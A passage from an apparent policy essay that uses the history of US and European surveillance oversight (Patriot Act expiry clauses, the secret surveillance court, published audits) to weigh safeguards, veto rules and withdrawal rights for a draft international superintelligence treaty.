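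**Expiry dates** are slow to end surveillance powers. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, Section 215, was the legal basis for the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the September 11 attacks. The deadlines did force repeated public debates, which a permanent law would not have done.

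Courts have a better record when both sides can appear. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. The low number of rejections overstates its leniency, because judges often made the government change an application first. But normally only the government appears before it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. After Snowden revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2013, it could be challenged in ordinary courts. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

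Europe offers an encouraging precedent for a treaty, because an international court there has overruled an international body on surveillance. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications, although several member states kept similar laws of their own. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, the Executive Council would judge complaints against its own members.

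Published audits are probably the most useful safeguard. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a database of intercepted messages more than 278,000 times, including for donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI had by then tightened its procedures, and its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, though one large hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 figure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, reported in 2014 that the phone-records programme had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation. But auditors also need protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving too few to take official decisions.

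Shared control can prevent abuse if the partners don't want the same abuse. Suppose each government on a council independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to some abuse and a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified inspection. Two governments would both approve the abuse 9% of the time and the inspection 81% of the time. With five governments, each holding a veto, the abuse would be approved only 0.2% of the time, but the inspection would be approved only 59% of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and they could tolerate the most likely abuse, monitoring their own citizens, in each other.

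The right to leave a treaty is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with a ban. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave with three months' notice, which puts some pressure on the others to treat them fairly. In three months, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete seven consecutive training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Requiring members to give up their chips before leaving would make their exit safer, but few governments would then dare to leave.
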